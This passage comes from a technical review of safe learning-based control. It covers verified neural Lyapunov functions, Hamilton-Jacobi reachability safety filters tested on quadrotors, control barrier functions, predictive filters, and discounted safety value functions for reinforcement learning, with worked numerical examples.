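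This result is weaker than the theorem in one respect. The team found the theoretical error bands too conservative for efficient learning and set β to 2 instead. For a bell curve, two standard deviations on either side of the mean cover about 95% of the probability, but this applies to one state at a time. The model could be wrong at any of the thousands of points in a grid, so the probability that the whole set is safe is lower than 95%, and the paper does not calculate it.

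The assumptions are also demanding. The agent needs an initial safe policy, a valid error band, Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the policy, and full knowledge of the current state. The dynamics must be deterministic, with noise only in the measurements. The grid restricts the method to systems with few state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the pendulum's angle and speed require 10,000 checks, while a system with six variables requires a trillion. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using a finer grid only where necessary, but they did not test this.

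### A neural network as the Lyapunov function

A poorly shaped V can also make the certified set too small. The level sets of a quadratic function such as x² + v² are ellipses, or ellipsoids in higher dimensions. If the true region of attraction has another shape, even the largest ellipse that fits inside may leave out much of it.

Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, therefore let a neural network learn the shape. Their V is the sum of the squares of the network's outputs, so it is never negative. They also restrict each layer so that only a zero input gives a zero output, which makes V zero only at the resting point. The first Lyapunov condition then holds whatever the network learns, and only the fall in V needs checking. *PolarNet* (2026) builds more into the network, so that V cannot have a second minimum where a path might appear to settle.

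Richards and colleagues train V as a classifier. Ideally, V would be below 1 at every state from which the system returns to rest and above 1 everywhere else, but these states aren't known in advance. The researchers start from a small certified level set and simulate the system from states just outside it. A path that enters the certified set will continue to the resting point, so its starting state also belongs to the region of attraction. The network learns from states labeled this way, a grid check certifies the largest level set that passes, and the procedure repeats.

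On a simulated pendulum with a fixed controller, the certified set grew to cover most of the true region of attraction. It was larger than the sets from two standard methods, one that linearizes the dynamics and one that searches for a polynomial V. The polynomial method did badly because it could not account for the motor's torque limit. The certified set can also shrink during training, but a bad V can only reduce coverage, because every set still has to pass the grid check.

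### Propose and verify

Richards and colleagues certified an existing controller. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) learned the controller and V together for systems with known equations. They also replaced the grid with an exact search for violations.

Their method alternates between two programs. The *learner* adjusts V and the controller to minimise a penalty that they call the Lyapunov risk. At each sampled state x, the penalty is

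max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x)) + V(0)²

where V̇ is the rate at which V changes along the system's path. The first term penalises a negative V, the second a rising V, and the third a V that isn't zero at the resting point. A penalty of zero means that V has passed at every sampled state, but it could still fail somewhere in between.

The *falsifier* then searches the region for a state where V fails the Lyapunov conditions. If it finds one, it adds this counterexample to the training data and the learner tries again. If there are none, V is a Lyapunov function and the proof is complete. The falsifier uses dReal, a program that solves systems of nonlinear inequalities. dReal allows for small numerical errors in one direction only, so it may report a violation that doesn't exist but can't miss a real one. A false alarm only gives the learner an unnecessary training example.

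Chang and colleagues tested the method on four systems with two to six state variables. The certified regions were 300% to 600% larger than those from the standard linear method. But computing time rose steeply. A two-link balancing robot (four variables) needed about 235 times as much time for learning and about 760 times as much for the search as a pendulum (two variables). For the two hardest systems, this robot and a hovering fan with six variables, the team had to relax the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so the proofs cover only the relaxed conditions.

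Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, extended the loop to systems with random disturbances, where V isn't guaranteed to fall at every step. They require V to fall on average until the system reaches its target. Suppose the system must reach the target, without entering the failure set, with a probability of at least 95%. V must then be at most 1 at the starting states and at least 20 in the failure set. A non-negative quantity that falls on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of rising from 1 to 20, so the system fails with a probability of at most 5%, however long it runs. The probabilities of the disturbances must be known for the method to work. The team tested it on three simulated tasks.

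### Verified results in 2026

Many verifiers work by bounding and splitting. The system from the first section that replaces x with x³ at each step is a simple example. With V = x², V falls by x² − x⁶ at each step. To prove that this is positive between 0.5 and 0.9, a program can first note that x² is at least 0.25 and x⁶ is at most 0.53. The fall is then at least −0.28, which proves nothing, so the program splits the range:

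| Range of x | x² is at least | x⁶ is at most | V falls by at least | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.53 | −0.28 | split at 0.7 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.13 | proved |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | −0.04 | split at 0.8 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.23 | proved |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.11 | proved |

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading verifier does this for neural networks. The verifier uses sloping lines as bounds, which fit more closely than constants, and processes tens of thousands of pieces at a time on a graphics processor. V does not fall at the resting point, so verifiers usually leave out a small neighbourhood around it. The proof then shows only that the system gets very close to rest.

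Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues published some of the strongest results in *Hyperlyve* in November 2026. Their V is a piecewise linear network, like a surface made of flat tiles. On each tile, V is lowest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to prove that V is positive. The slope of V is constant on each tile, so only the dynamics vary there, which makes it much easier to prove that V falls. The check uses the exact nonlinear equations.

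| System | State variables | Tiles | Time to find and verify V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a neural network controller | 2 | 37 | 11 s |
| Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection | 3 | 10,868 | 43 s |
| Two-link robot arm with a neural network controller | 4 | 3,010 | 3,194 s |
| Epidemic in 5 linked populations | 5 | 46 | 10 s |
| Epidemic in 10 linked populations | 10 | 107 | 77 s |

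The robot arm took about 40 times as long as an epidemic model with more than twice as many variables, so the running time depends on more than the number of variables. The epidemic model has simple equations and no controller. For the arm, two rival programs ran out of time after an hour, and a third produced no usable certificate. Hyperlyve certified the arm only for joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the resting position, with a similar limit on the speeds.

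The arm also shows why a search for violations is necessary. In an early round of training, Hyperlyve found violations on 545 tiles. In a late round, only one tile still had a violation, and random samples could easily have missed it. Hyperlyve found a violation there in 13 seconds, while alpha-beta-CROWN took 53 minutes.

Another test used a system for which mathematicians have proved that no polynomial can serve as a Lyapunov function over the whole plane. Hyperlyve learned and certified a V for it in 8 seconds on a small box and 19 seconds on one ten times as wide. The impossibility proof doesn't apply to a limited region, which makes this result less remarkable. Fossil, a rival program that does use polynomials, solved the small box in 12 seconds but ran out of time on the large one.

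The size of the box can also overstate the region of attraction, because a path may leave the box before it reaches the resting point, even if V falls everywhere inside. Only level sets of V that fit inside the box are sure to belong to the region of attraction, unless a separate argument shows that no path can leave the box.

These level sets can take up very little of the box when there are many variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, for a ring of connected components with one state variable each, the level set filled 87% of the box with two components, 30% with four, 6% with six and 0.85% with eight. Much of this decline is due to geometry, since the largest ball that fits in a box fills 79% of it in two dimensions but only 1.6% in eight. A certificate for eight variables may therefore be valid and still exclude most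 of the states in which an engineer wants to use the system.

Other work from 2026 is on a similar scale. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trains the controller together with V and leaves higher-dimensional systems to future research. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), dReal confirmed the certificate of a controller for a levitating iron ball, a system with three state variables. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that verifying their kind of V is co-NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

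### What exactly has someone proved?

Papers on learned certificates make claims of three different strengths:

| Claim | What holds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for the true system | V falls for every next state that the true dynamics can produce | An assumption, such as the error limit B, may be false |
| Proved for the model | V falls throughout the region if the dynamics are those of the model | The true system may behave differently |
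| Trained to look like a certificate | V falls at most or all of the states in the data | V may rise at a state that nobody sampled |

The theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues is of the first kind, subject to its assumptions and with probability at least 1 − δ. The proofs by Chang and colleagues and by Yarbrough and colleagues are for given equations. Those equations are the true system in a simulation, but for a physical robot arm they are a model that omits factors such as worn joints and delays, so the same proof would be of the second kind.

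Sometimes the model is itself a neural network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark in which verifiers must certify a controller for a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small network that approximates them, so verifiers don't have to handle trigonometric functions. A successful proof therefore applies to the network, which approximates equations that themselves approximate a real quadrotor.

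Such a proof can extend to the true system if V falls by more in the model than the model's errors can raise it. Suppose V falls by at least 0.1 at each step in the model and has a Lipschitz constant of 5. If the true next state is always within 0.01 of the prediction, V is at most 0.05 higher than predicted and still falls. If the error can reach 0.03, V may be 0.15 higher than predicted, so it may rise. Li and colleagues describe a check that allows for any disturbance up to a given size and proves that the system stays inside the level set. The disturbance could represent model error, but an engineer would still have to justify the bound on its size.

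Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, show how difficult it is to certify a controller when the model comes from data. Their algorithm learns the policy, the model and a certificate together. The certificate is a *barrier function*, which proves that the system never leaves a safe set but not that it comes to rest. Their argument requires an error band that always contains the true next state, and they say that how to obtain one is an open question. In its place, they use the spread of predictions from several networks trained from different random starting points. They also look for violations by random sampling, which can miss some. On four simulated tasks with two to four state variables, the algorithm had no safety violations during training, whereas earlier methods had at least 80 even on a simple pendulum. These results are good evidence that the method works on these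 tasks, but they don't prove that it is safe.

Kushwaha and Biron find that the field has moved decisively towards model-free methods since 2017. This makes claims of the first two kinds harder to establish, because without a model of the dynamics, a verifier can check only the steps the system has already taken.

The off-policy method of Gill and Constantiescu belongs to the third kind. Their V depends on both the state and the action, so the agent can reuse data from older policies. For each recorded step, the agent compares V for the old state and action with V for the next state and the action its current policy would take there. The training penalises V if it is negative or falls too slowly, and penalises the policy if V does not fall. After training on a pendulum, V still rose at some states along the simulated paths, though at fewer than with two earlier methods. A theorem on "almost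 Lyapunov" functions allows for a few small violations near the resting point, but Gill and Constantiescu did not check that its conditions hold. In a quadrotor simulation with 13 state variables, their policy followed the intended path more accurately than the policies from two rival algorithms. They acknowledge that the method lacks theoretical support and leave stability guarantees to future work.

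## Reachability analysis as a supervisor for a learning robot

The Lyapunov methods all change the learner, by limiting its choices, correcting its updates or certifying each new policy. Claire Tomlin and her students at Stanford and Berkeley instead put a second controller between an unmodified learner and the motors. This controller takes over only when the learner's next move could make a crash unavoidable.

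*A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Akametalu, 2018), a thesis from this group, gives an early example of the danger. In 1967 the controller of NASA's X-15 rocket plane, which adjusted itself during flight, began to oscillate. The pilot could not pull out of a dive, and the aircraft broke apart, killing him. Researchers who later tested learning machines relied on makeshift protection, such as a trained pilot ready to take over a helicopter, an empty track for a car or a safety net around a quadrotor.

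### A game against the worst disturbance

The safety equation in the first section had one player, the controller. HJ reachability adds a disturbance w, which can take any value within a given range:

V(s) = min { m(s), max over a of [ min over w of V(f(s, a, w)) ] }

The controller picks the action a that makes the next state as safe as possible, assuming the disturbance w will then take the value that makes it as dangerous as possible. Bansal and colleagues point out that this order lets the disturbance respond instantly to the controller's choice. Real wind does not respond to motor commands, but the guarantee has to cover the worst possible gust for whatever command the controller picks.

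In the 1950s and 60s, Rufus Isaacs developed the theory of such games at the RAND Corporation, where Richard Bellman was his colleague. According to Hsu and colleagues, he showed that a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pursuer catches an evader, can be turned into one of degree, such as how close the pursuer gets. The best strategies for the second question are also best for the first. The margin function likewise replaces "does the car hit the wall?" with "how close does the car get?", and the answer is a number that a computer can improve step by step.

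The computation starts by setting V equal to the margin, as if every state that has not failed yet were safe. Each round of the equation then extends the calculation by one time step. Suppose a car's brakes can slow it by anywhere from 4 to 5 m/s². The worst case is 4, and with steps of one second, a car at 20 m/s needs at least 18 metres to count as safe after one round, 32 after two, then 42, 48 and 50. Further rounds change nothing, because the car has stopped by then. The result matches the 50 metres for the wet road in the first section.

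### The safety filter

A physical system moves continuously, so it can leave the safe set only by crossing the edge. Inside the set the learner can therefore do anything it likes:

- if V(s) > 0, apply the learner's action;
- otherwise, apply the action with the best worst-case value of V.

A digital controller acts at intervals, so it has to look one step ahead and reject any action that could make V negative. Suppose it acts ten times a second, and a learner that has not yet learned to brake is coasting at 20 m/s. At 53 metres from the wall, another tenth of a second of coasting takes the car to 51 metres, which is still enough room to stop. The next step would take it to 49 metres, which is too close, so the controller brakes at 51. The car stops 1 metre from the wall if the brakes deliver 4 m/s² and 11 metres from it if they deliver 5 m/s².

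This is a *safety filter*, a monitor with a fallback policy, which overrides another policy's action only when safety requires it. Hsu and colleagues prove a theorem that covers many designs:

*Suppose the monitor accepts an action only if the fallback policy can keep the system safe afterwards, and the filter replaces every action that fails this test with one that passes. If the fallback's own action passes at the start, the system stays safe forever, whatever the other policy proposes.*

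The proof is that every accepted action leads to a state from which the fallback still works, so the next step always has at least one acceptable action, the fallback's. The fallback must stay available, but it may never have to run.

The theorem places no conditions on the policy being filtered, which could be a half-trained neural network. In *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) argue that controllers built from data need safety filters because they often cannot provide formal guarantees themselves.

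A perfect filter also does not reduce the performance a safe policy can achieve. If it uses the whole safe set, it rejects only actions that could take the system out of that set, which a safe policy could never use. Engineers can then design the filter without knowing the task, and the learner can optimise the task without considering safety. In practice, nobody can compute a perfect filter for most robots, so real filters also reject some harmless actions.

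### From a fixed bound to a learned one

Gillula (2013) wrapped a learner inside a reachability controller this way in *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, a Stanford thesis supervised by Tomlin. In one test, a quadrotor had to keep a ground vehicle in its field of view at all times while learning how the vehicle moved. The vehicle was treated as the disturbance because its dynamics were unknown but had known limits.

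The limits are hard to choose. Limits that are too wide shrink the safe set until the learner can hardly move, but if they are too narrow, the guarantee is false and the robot may crash.

Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, therefore let the limits vary from state to state and learned them during operation. Their system periodically recomputed the safe set while reinforcement learning continued. With it, a real quadrotor learned an altitude controller that outperformed the one the researchers had tuned by hand. To their knowledge, no earlier robotics algorithm had learned worst-case disturbances during operation to guarantee safety.

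In 2014 Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues at Berkeley turned to Gaussian processes to model the disturbance. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, consolidated this line of work, and a journal published the paper in 2019. They set three aims for any safe learning framework:

- **High confidence:** it keeps the system safe with high probability, given what is known about the system and its surroundings.
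- **Modularity:** it works with any learning algorithm, without changes to that algorithm.
- **Minimal intervention:** it interferes only when strictly necessary and returns control as soon as possible.

By these standards, they say Perkins and Barto's switching agent has solid guarantees but object that it substantially constrains the learner. They also note that the Gaussian-process work of Berkenkamp and colleagues covers only the return to a resting point. That method cannot express the requirement that the robot stay off the floor.

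Their own method measures the disturbance as the gap between what the model predicts and what happens. If the model predicts that a quadrotor will accelerate upwards at 0.5 m/s² but it accelerates at 0.1 m/s², the disturbance at that height and speed is −0.4 m/s². A Gaussian process turns these measurements into a mean and a standard deviation for every state. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, becomes the range of the disturbance in the game.

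As in Berkenkamp and colleagues' pendulum test, the 95% applies to each state separately, so the chance that all the intervals are right at once is lower. But Fisac and colleagues prove that the intervals do not all have to be right. If they are right at every state where V equals some level, say 2, the safe action can always stop V from falling below 2 at those states. A system that starts with V above 2 and takes the safe action whenever V reaches 2 therefore cannot cross that level, however wrong the model is elsewhere.

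The ordinary rule can't use this result because it acts only when V reaches zero, and by then the system may have passed the last level at which the model was right. The filter therefore needs a way to detect that the model is failing.

### Retreating when the model fails

Recomputing a safe set takes seconds or minutes, whereas a quadrotor can fall 1.5 metres in about half a second. Fisac and colleagues therefore added a faster check that runs between recomputations. After each new measurement, the Gaussian process updates its estimate of the disturbance at the current state. The filter then calculates the probability that the disturbance still lies inside the interval used to compute the safe set, and takes the safe action if this probability falls below a threshold.

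Suppose the old estimate was 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². The safe set then allows for disturbances between −0.98 and 0.98. If the standard deviation stays the same and the threshold is 80%, the check works like this:

| New estimate of the disturbance | Chance that it lies within ±0.98 | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | leaves the learner in control |
| 0.5 m/s² | 83% | leaves the learner in control |
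| 1.0 m/s² | 48% | takes the safe action |

The model predicts that the safe action will move the quadrotor towards states with a higher V. If the model looks reliable again there, the learner regains control.

This check guarantees only that the safe action stops V from falling at that moment, with at least the calculated probability. A stronger check would calculate the probability that the model is right along an entire level of V between zero and the current value, which would protect the system from then on. This requires a joint probability over many states, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 at a time. The experiments used the weaker check.

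Akametalu's thesis describes a related check that shrinks the permitted region. When a measured disturbance falls outside its interval or comes too close to the edge, the current value of V becomes the new minimum for permitted states. In a test flight with intervals that were far too narrow, a quadrotor without the check hit the ground twice in a row. With the check, it retreated to the safest state according to its model. This left it almost no room to move, but the model was wrong everywhere, and Akametalu considers a temporary restriction preferable to a crash.

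### The quadrotor experiments

Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on real quadrotors in a room with motion-capture cameras. A conventional onboard controller kept the vehicle level and stopped it drifting sideways, so the learner only had to control altitude. The state was height and vertical speed, and the failure set was any height below the floor or above 2.8 metres. The learner used a policy-gradient algorithm to follow a target height that changed over time.

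In the first experiment, the quadrotor started in mid-air with all the learner's parameters set to zero, so the learner's first action was to switch off the motors. The safe set assumed disturbances of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction and was not updated. When the falling quadrotor reached the edge of the safe set, the filter applied full thrust and brought it to a hover just above the floor. For some time the learner kept commanding a descent and the filter kept overriding it. After about 40 seconds the learner began to climb towards its target. After 60 seconds it was roughly following a path that alternated between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 metres, and the filter intervened only on the steep descents.

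The quadrotor never crashed, but the filter slowed its learning. The algorithm learns from the results of its own actions, and while the filter controls the quadrotor, it gets little information about what those actions would have done.

The second experiment tested the learned intervals. The quadrotor began with a reasonable hand-tuned policy and the same cautious safe set. After 10 seconds of flight, the system fitted a Gaussian process to the data and took about 2 seconds to compute a new safe set, which was too large. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances near the edges of the new intervals, and the filter repeatedly kept it away from the floor. A third safe set, based on 20 seconds of data, was between the first two in size. After that, the filter no longer intervened because of doubts about the model. The quadrotor stayed inside the safe set that the system eventually settled on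 for the whole experiment, even before the system had computed it.

For the third experiment, the team used a lighter quadrotor, which wind affects more, and assumed disturbances of up to 2 m/s². About 45 seconds into the flight, they switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards, so its effect grew as the quadrotor descended. The quadrotor used some of its thrust to stay level in the airflow, which disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model did not include.

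Without the online check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, it detected the mismatch as it approached the floor, climbed away and avoided the windy region for the rest of the flight. Both flights used the same safe set, which the system did not update, so the different outcomes were due to the check.

The fan result goes beyond the theory, which assumes that the disturbance is an unknown but fixed function of the state. Switching on a fan in mid-flight breaks that assumption. The test was fairly easy, though, because the wind was weakest where the quadrotor first met it. A sudden gust close to the floor would have left less time to react.

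### Why grids stop at about six variables

These experiments were possible because altitude needs only two state variables. The usual method stores V at each point of a grid and repeatedly applies the game equation there. As with Berkenkamp and colleagues' grid, 100 values for each of six variables make a trillion points, and storing one number for each would take about 8 terabytes. Halving the spacing doubles the points along each axis, which multiplies the total by 64. In every round, the computer also has to compare the available actions at every point, each against the worst disturbance.

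The computation cannot simply skip most of the grid, because the value of a state depends on the states that follow it, and the aim is to cover every situation the robot might get into. Akametalu puts the practical limit at about six variables, as do Hsu and colleagues. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* puts it at five and mentions a four-variable computation that took three days. The state of a quadrotor that moves and tilts freely has 12 variables.

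Some systems split into parts that hardly affect one another. If a model with ten variables separates into parts with four, four and two, the grids need about 200 million points in total instead of 10^20. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) combined this splitting with coarser grids and with warm starts, which begin each computation from an earlier solution, and applied the combination to a quadcopter model with ten variables. For systems that do not split, researchers have trained neural networks to approximate V, which gives up the guarantee, or have accepted a smaller safe set that is easier to find.

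### Control barrier functions

Another drawback of switching at the edge of the safe set is that the filter turns on and off rapidly when the learner keeps trying to leave. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, illustrate this with a simulated pendulum that has to stay within 0.3 radians (17 degrees) of upright while its input pushes as hard as possible one way and then the other. Their simplest filter, which takes its safe set from a Lyapunov function, keeps the pendulum within the limits, but the motor command chatters and the safe set covers only a small part of the permitted states. HJ reachability, computed on a 101-by-201 grid, finds a larger safe set but does not by itself make the switching smoother.

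One remedy is to train the learner to stay away from the edge of the safe set. Akametalu added a penalty that grows without limit as V approaches zero, and tested it on a simulated cart that had to swing up a pendulum without leaving a one-metre track. The learner learned the swing-up faster, and the filter intervened less often. But this method requires changing the learning algorithm, so it gives up some of the modularity that Fisac and colleagues wanted.

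A *control barrier function* makes the filter itself smoother. It is a function h of the state that is at least zero throughout a safe set and negative outside it. In its simplest form, the condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. For h to be valid, every state in the safe set must have an available action that meets the condition. The filter then chooses the permitted action closest to the one proposed.

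Suppose a robot whose speed the controller sets directly is at position 6, there is a wall at position 10, and α is 0.5. The distance to the wall, h, is 4 and may fall by at most 0.5 × 4 = 2 per second. If the learner proposes a speed of 3, the filter cuts it to 2. If it proposes 1.5, the filter does not change it. At position 8 the limit is 1, and at position 9 it is 0.5. A robot that always moves at the limit keeps getting closer to the wall but never touches it.

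Distance alone does not work for a car, because a car cannot change its speed instantly. A car 10 metres from the wall would have to be going no faster than 5 m/s, and if it is going 20 m/s, it cannot brake to that speed in time. Bajelani and van Heusden (2024) call this a notable challenge for barrier functions, since the filter's optimisation problem may have no solution when actions are limited.

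The car's safety value V = d − v²/(2a) does work, because full braking always stops it from falling. Hsu and colleagues point out that this holds generally. Wherever V is smooth enough, it is itself a valid barrier function for the largest possible safe set. For a car at 20 m/s with brakes that reliably deliver 5 m/s², and with α = 0.5 again, the two kinds of filter compare as follows:

| Distance to the wall | V | Switching filter | Barrier filter |
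|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | allows any action | allows acceleration up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | allows any action | allows coasting but no acceleration |
| 60 m | 20 m | allows any action | requires braking at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 50 m | 10 m | allows any action | requires braking at 3.75 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 0 m | requires full braking | requires full braking |

The barrier filter brakes more gently than the switching filter because it starts sooner, so it also interferes in many states where the switching filter would not. A larger α lets the learner get closer to h = 0 before the filter acts. But if the controller updates once every 0.1 seconds, α has to stay below 10, or h could fall below zero between two updates.

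Barrier functions are closely related to Lyapunov's method. Peter Wieland and colleagues introduced control barrier functions, and Aaron Ames and colleagues refined them in 2014 and applied them to adaptive cruise control. The idea grew out of control Lyapunov functions, which some available action can lower in every state. When the action enters the dynamics linearly, as motor forces often do, the filter only has to solve a small optimisation problem at each step, which a computer can do quickly.

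As with Lyapunov functions, finding h is the difficult part. Hsu and colleagues report that existing methods tend to work only for certain types of system and to scale poorly.

Learning systems can use barrier functions much as the Berkeley group used V. *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* (2017) combines them with a Gaussian process that learns a quadrotor's three-dimensional dynamics during flight. The method saves computing time by checking fewer points where the model is more certain. A filter can also supervise a person. *Safety with Agency* (2025) presents one for assisted racing that draws on both HJ reachability and barrier functions. It changes the driver's actions as little as possible and needs no model of the driver's intentions.

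### Predictive filters

A filter can work out during operation whether the current state is safe, instead of relying on a function computed in advance for all states. It simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and checks that the system reaches a small set of known safe states without failing on the way. For the car, the fallback is full braking, and the known safe states are those in which it is stopped in front of the wall.

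Suppose the car is 45 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and the learner selects coasting for the next tenth of a second. Coasting would leave the car 43 metres from the wall, and with reliable brakes it could then stop in 40, so the filter allows it. At 41 metres, coasting would leave only 39, so the filter brakes instead. It already checked one step earlier that this braking manoeuvre would stop the car in time.

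How far ahead the filter simulates affects how much it permits. If it simulates only 3 seconds of braking at 5 m/s², it cannot confirm that a car going faster than 15 m/s will stop, so it would limit the car to 15 m/s even on an empty road.

When the model is uncertain, the filter has to account for every path the system might take. If the brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s², the car may stop anywhere from 40 to 50 metres ahead, and that whole range must be short of the wall. At each step, more advanced filters search for a complete plan instead of relying on a ready-made fallback. The plan must end in a safe state, and its first action should be as close as possible to the learner's. If the search fails, the filter can continue with the last plan that worked.

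This approach also suits places the robot has not mapped. The filter treats everything outside the known free space as a possible obstacle and limits the robot to speeds from which it can stop within that space. Hsu and colleagues prove that this keeps the robot safe, provided nothing else moves and its sensors never mistake an obstacle for free space.

### What each family needs

Wabersich and colleagues trace all three families to one idea, a set that the system never has to leave. The families developed fairly independently and differ mainly in when they do the work:

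| | HJ reachability | Control barrier functions | Predictive filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | V for the whole state space | a valid function h | a small set of safe states and often a fallback policy |
| Work at each step | look up V | solve a small optimisation problem | simulate or optimise a path |
| Safe set | the largest possible, up to numerical error | depends on h | depends on the fallback and how far the filter looks ahead |
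| Main obstacle | cost of the grid | finding h | computing time during operation |

All three can guarantee safety at all times, but only if the system matches the model and disturbances stay within their limits. Researchers increasingly combine them, for example by using V as the barrier function. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) covers these two approaches together.

The filter also needs the robot's state. Fisac and colleagues measured it with motion-capture cameras, which few robots have outside a laboratory. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists what a working filter needs besides correct optimisation: recent state estimates with justified error limits, a feasible correction, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

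People's movements are harder to put limits on than wind. If the filter assumes that every pedestrian might do the worst thing physically possible, the robot may find no safe way to move at all, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. Narrower limits based on how people usually behave let the robot move, but the guarantee fails when someone behaves unusually. A guarantee that holds with high probability may be good enough for a robot vacuum cleaner, but for a car, the rare events it leaves out may include the ones that matter most.

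Better fallback policies can reduce this caution without weakening the guarantee. A predictive filter checks the fallback's plan each time, so even a neural network that has not been proven safe can serve as the fallback. The more situations the fallback can recover from, the more freedom the filter can give the learner.

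## Computing reachable sets by reinforcement learning

A safety filter depends on its value function V, which can be computed on a grid only for systems with up to about six state variables. Tomlin's group at Berkeley therefore turned to reinforcement learning to compute V and the safe set defined by control theory. In earlier work, the group had used a control method to supervise a learning algorithm.

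RL algorithms learn from the states that a system passes through, and a neural network fills in the values between them, so they don't have to visit every point of a grid. They also don't need a model of the dynamics, only a record of what happened after each action. But most RL algorithms are designed for rewards that add up over time, whereas V is the lowest margin along a path.

### An equation with too many solutions

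Without a disturbance, the safety Bellman equation is

V(s) = min { m(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

If a car is parked 5 metres from a wall and never moves, its margin is always 5, so V should be 5. But the next state is the same as the present one, so the equation becomes V = min{5, V}, which is solved by 5 and also by any smaller number, such as 4, 0 or −7.

The same problem affects whole systems. Setting V to −1,000 everywhere solves the equation as long as no margin is below −1,000, even though this would mean that failure is unavoidable from every state. The correct V is always the largest solution.

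A grid computation finds the largest solution because it starts from the margin, which is never below the correct V, and works down. A neural network starts with arbitrary values. If its first estimate for the parked car is −7, the update gives min{5, −7} = −7. This estimate satisfies the equation, so the learner never corrects it.

Ordinary RL ensures a single solution by discounting. With γ = 0.9, each update of the ordinary Bellman equation shrinks the largest gap between two sets of estimates by at least 10%. Such an update is called a *contraction*, and repeating it leads to the same solution from any starting guess. The safety equation's update is not a contraction. For the parked car, the estimates −7 and 5 are 12 apart both before and after an update.

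### Letting the episode end at random

Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, found a discounted version of the problem whose numerical solution is unique. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, then used the same idea to make standard RL algorithms compute safe sets. Their equation is

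V(s) = (1 − γ) m(s) + γ min { m(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here γ can be read as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends immediately and only the present margin counts. Otherwise, the original equation applies.

For the parked car with γ = 0.9, the update now changes an estimate of −7 to 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−7) = −5.8, and then to −4.72. The error falls from 12 to 10.8 to 9.72, and 5 is the only value that the update leaves unchanged.

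Discounting also changes the answer. Suppose a system passes through three states with margins 3, 1 and −1 and stays in the last one forever. No action can prevent this, so the correct V is −1 in all three states. The discounted equation gives:

| State | Margin | Correct V | V with γ = 0.9 | V with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | −1 | −0.42 | 1.5 |
| Second | 1 | −1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Third | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

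With γ = 0.9, the second state scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, and the first scores 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.42. Both scores are negative, which correctly indicates that failure is unavoidable from either state. With γ = 0.5, the first state scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 and is wrongly classified as safe. This happens because an episode with an even chance of ending at each step often ends before the failure, so the large safety margin at the first state outweighs the later values. In this example, γ must be above about 0.82 for both scores to be negative.

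Discounting can misclassify unsafe states as safe, but not the reverse. Mixing in the present margin can only raise V, so the discounted safe set contains every truly safe state and possibly some from which failure is unavoidable.

Detecting a more distant failure requires a γ closer to 1. Suppose the margin is 1 until the system fails and −1 from then on. A state k steps before the failure then scores 1 − 2γ^k. With γ = 0.9, the score is positive 7 or more steps before the failure, so those states are wrongly treated as safe. The threshold rises to 69 steps with γ = 0.99 and 6,932 with γ = 0.9999. For a robot that acts ten times a second, the three thresholds are less than a second, about 7 seconds and more than 11 minutes before the failure.

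But a γ close to 1 slows learning, because each update may remove only a tiny part of the error. The usual compromise is to start with a low γ and raise it during training. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) started some runs with γ at 0.8 and repeatedly halved its distance from 1, up to 0.999999. When they started at 0.99, learning was extremely slow and the network did not learn V well.

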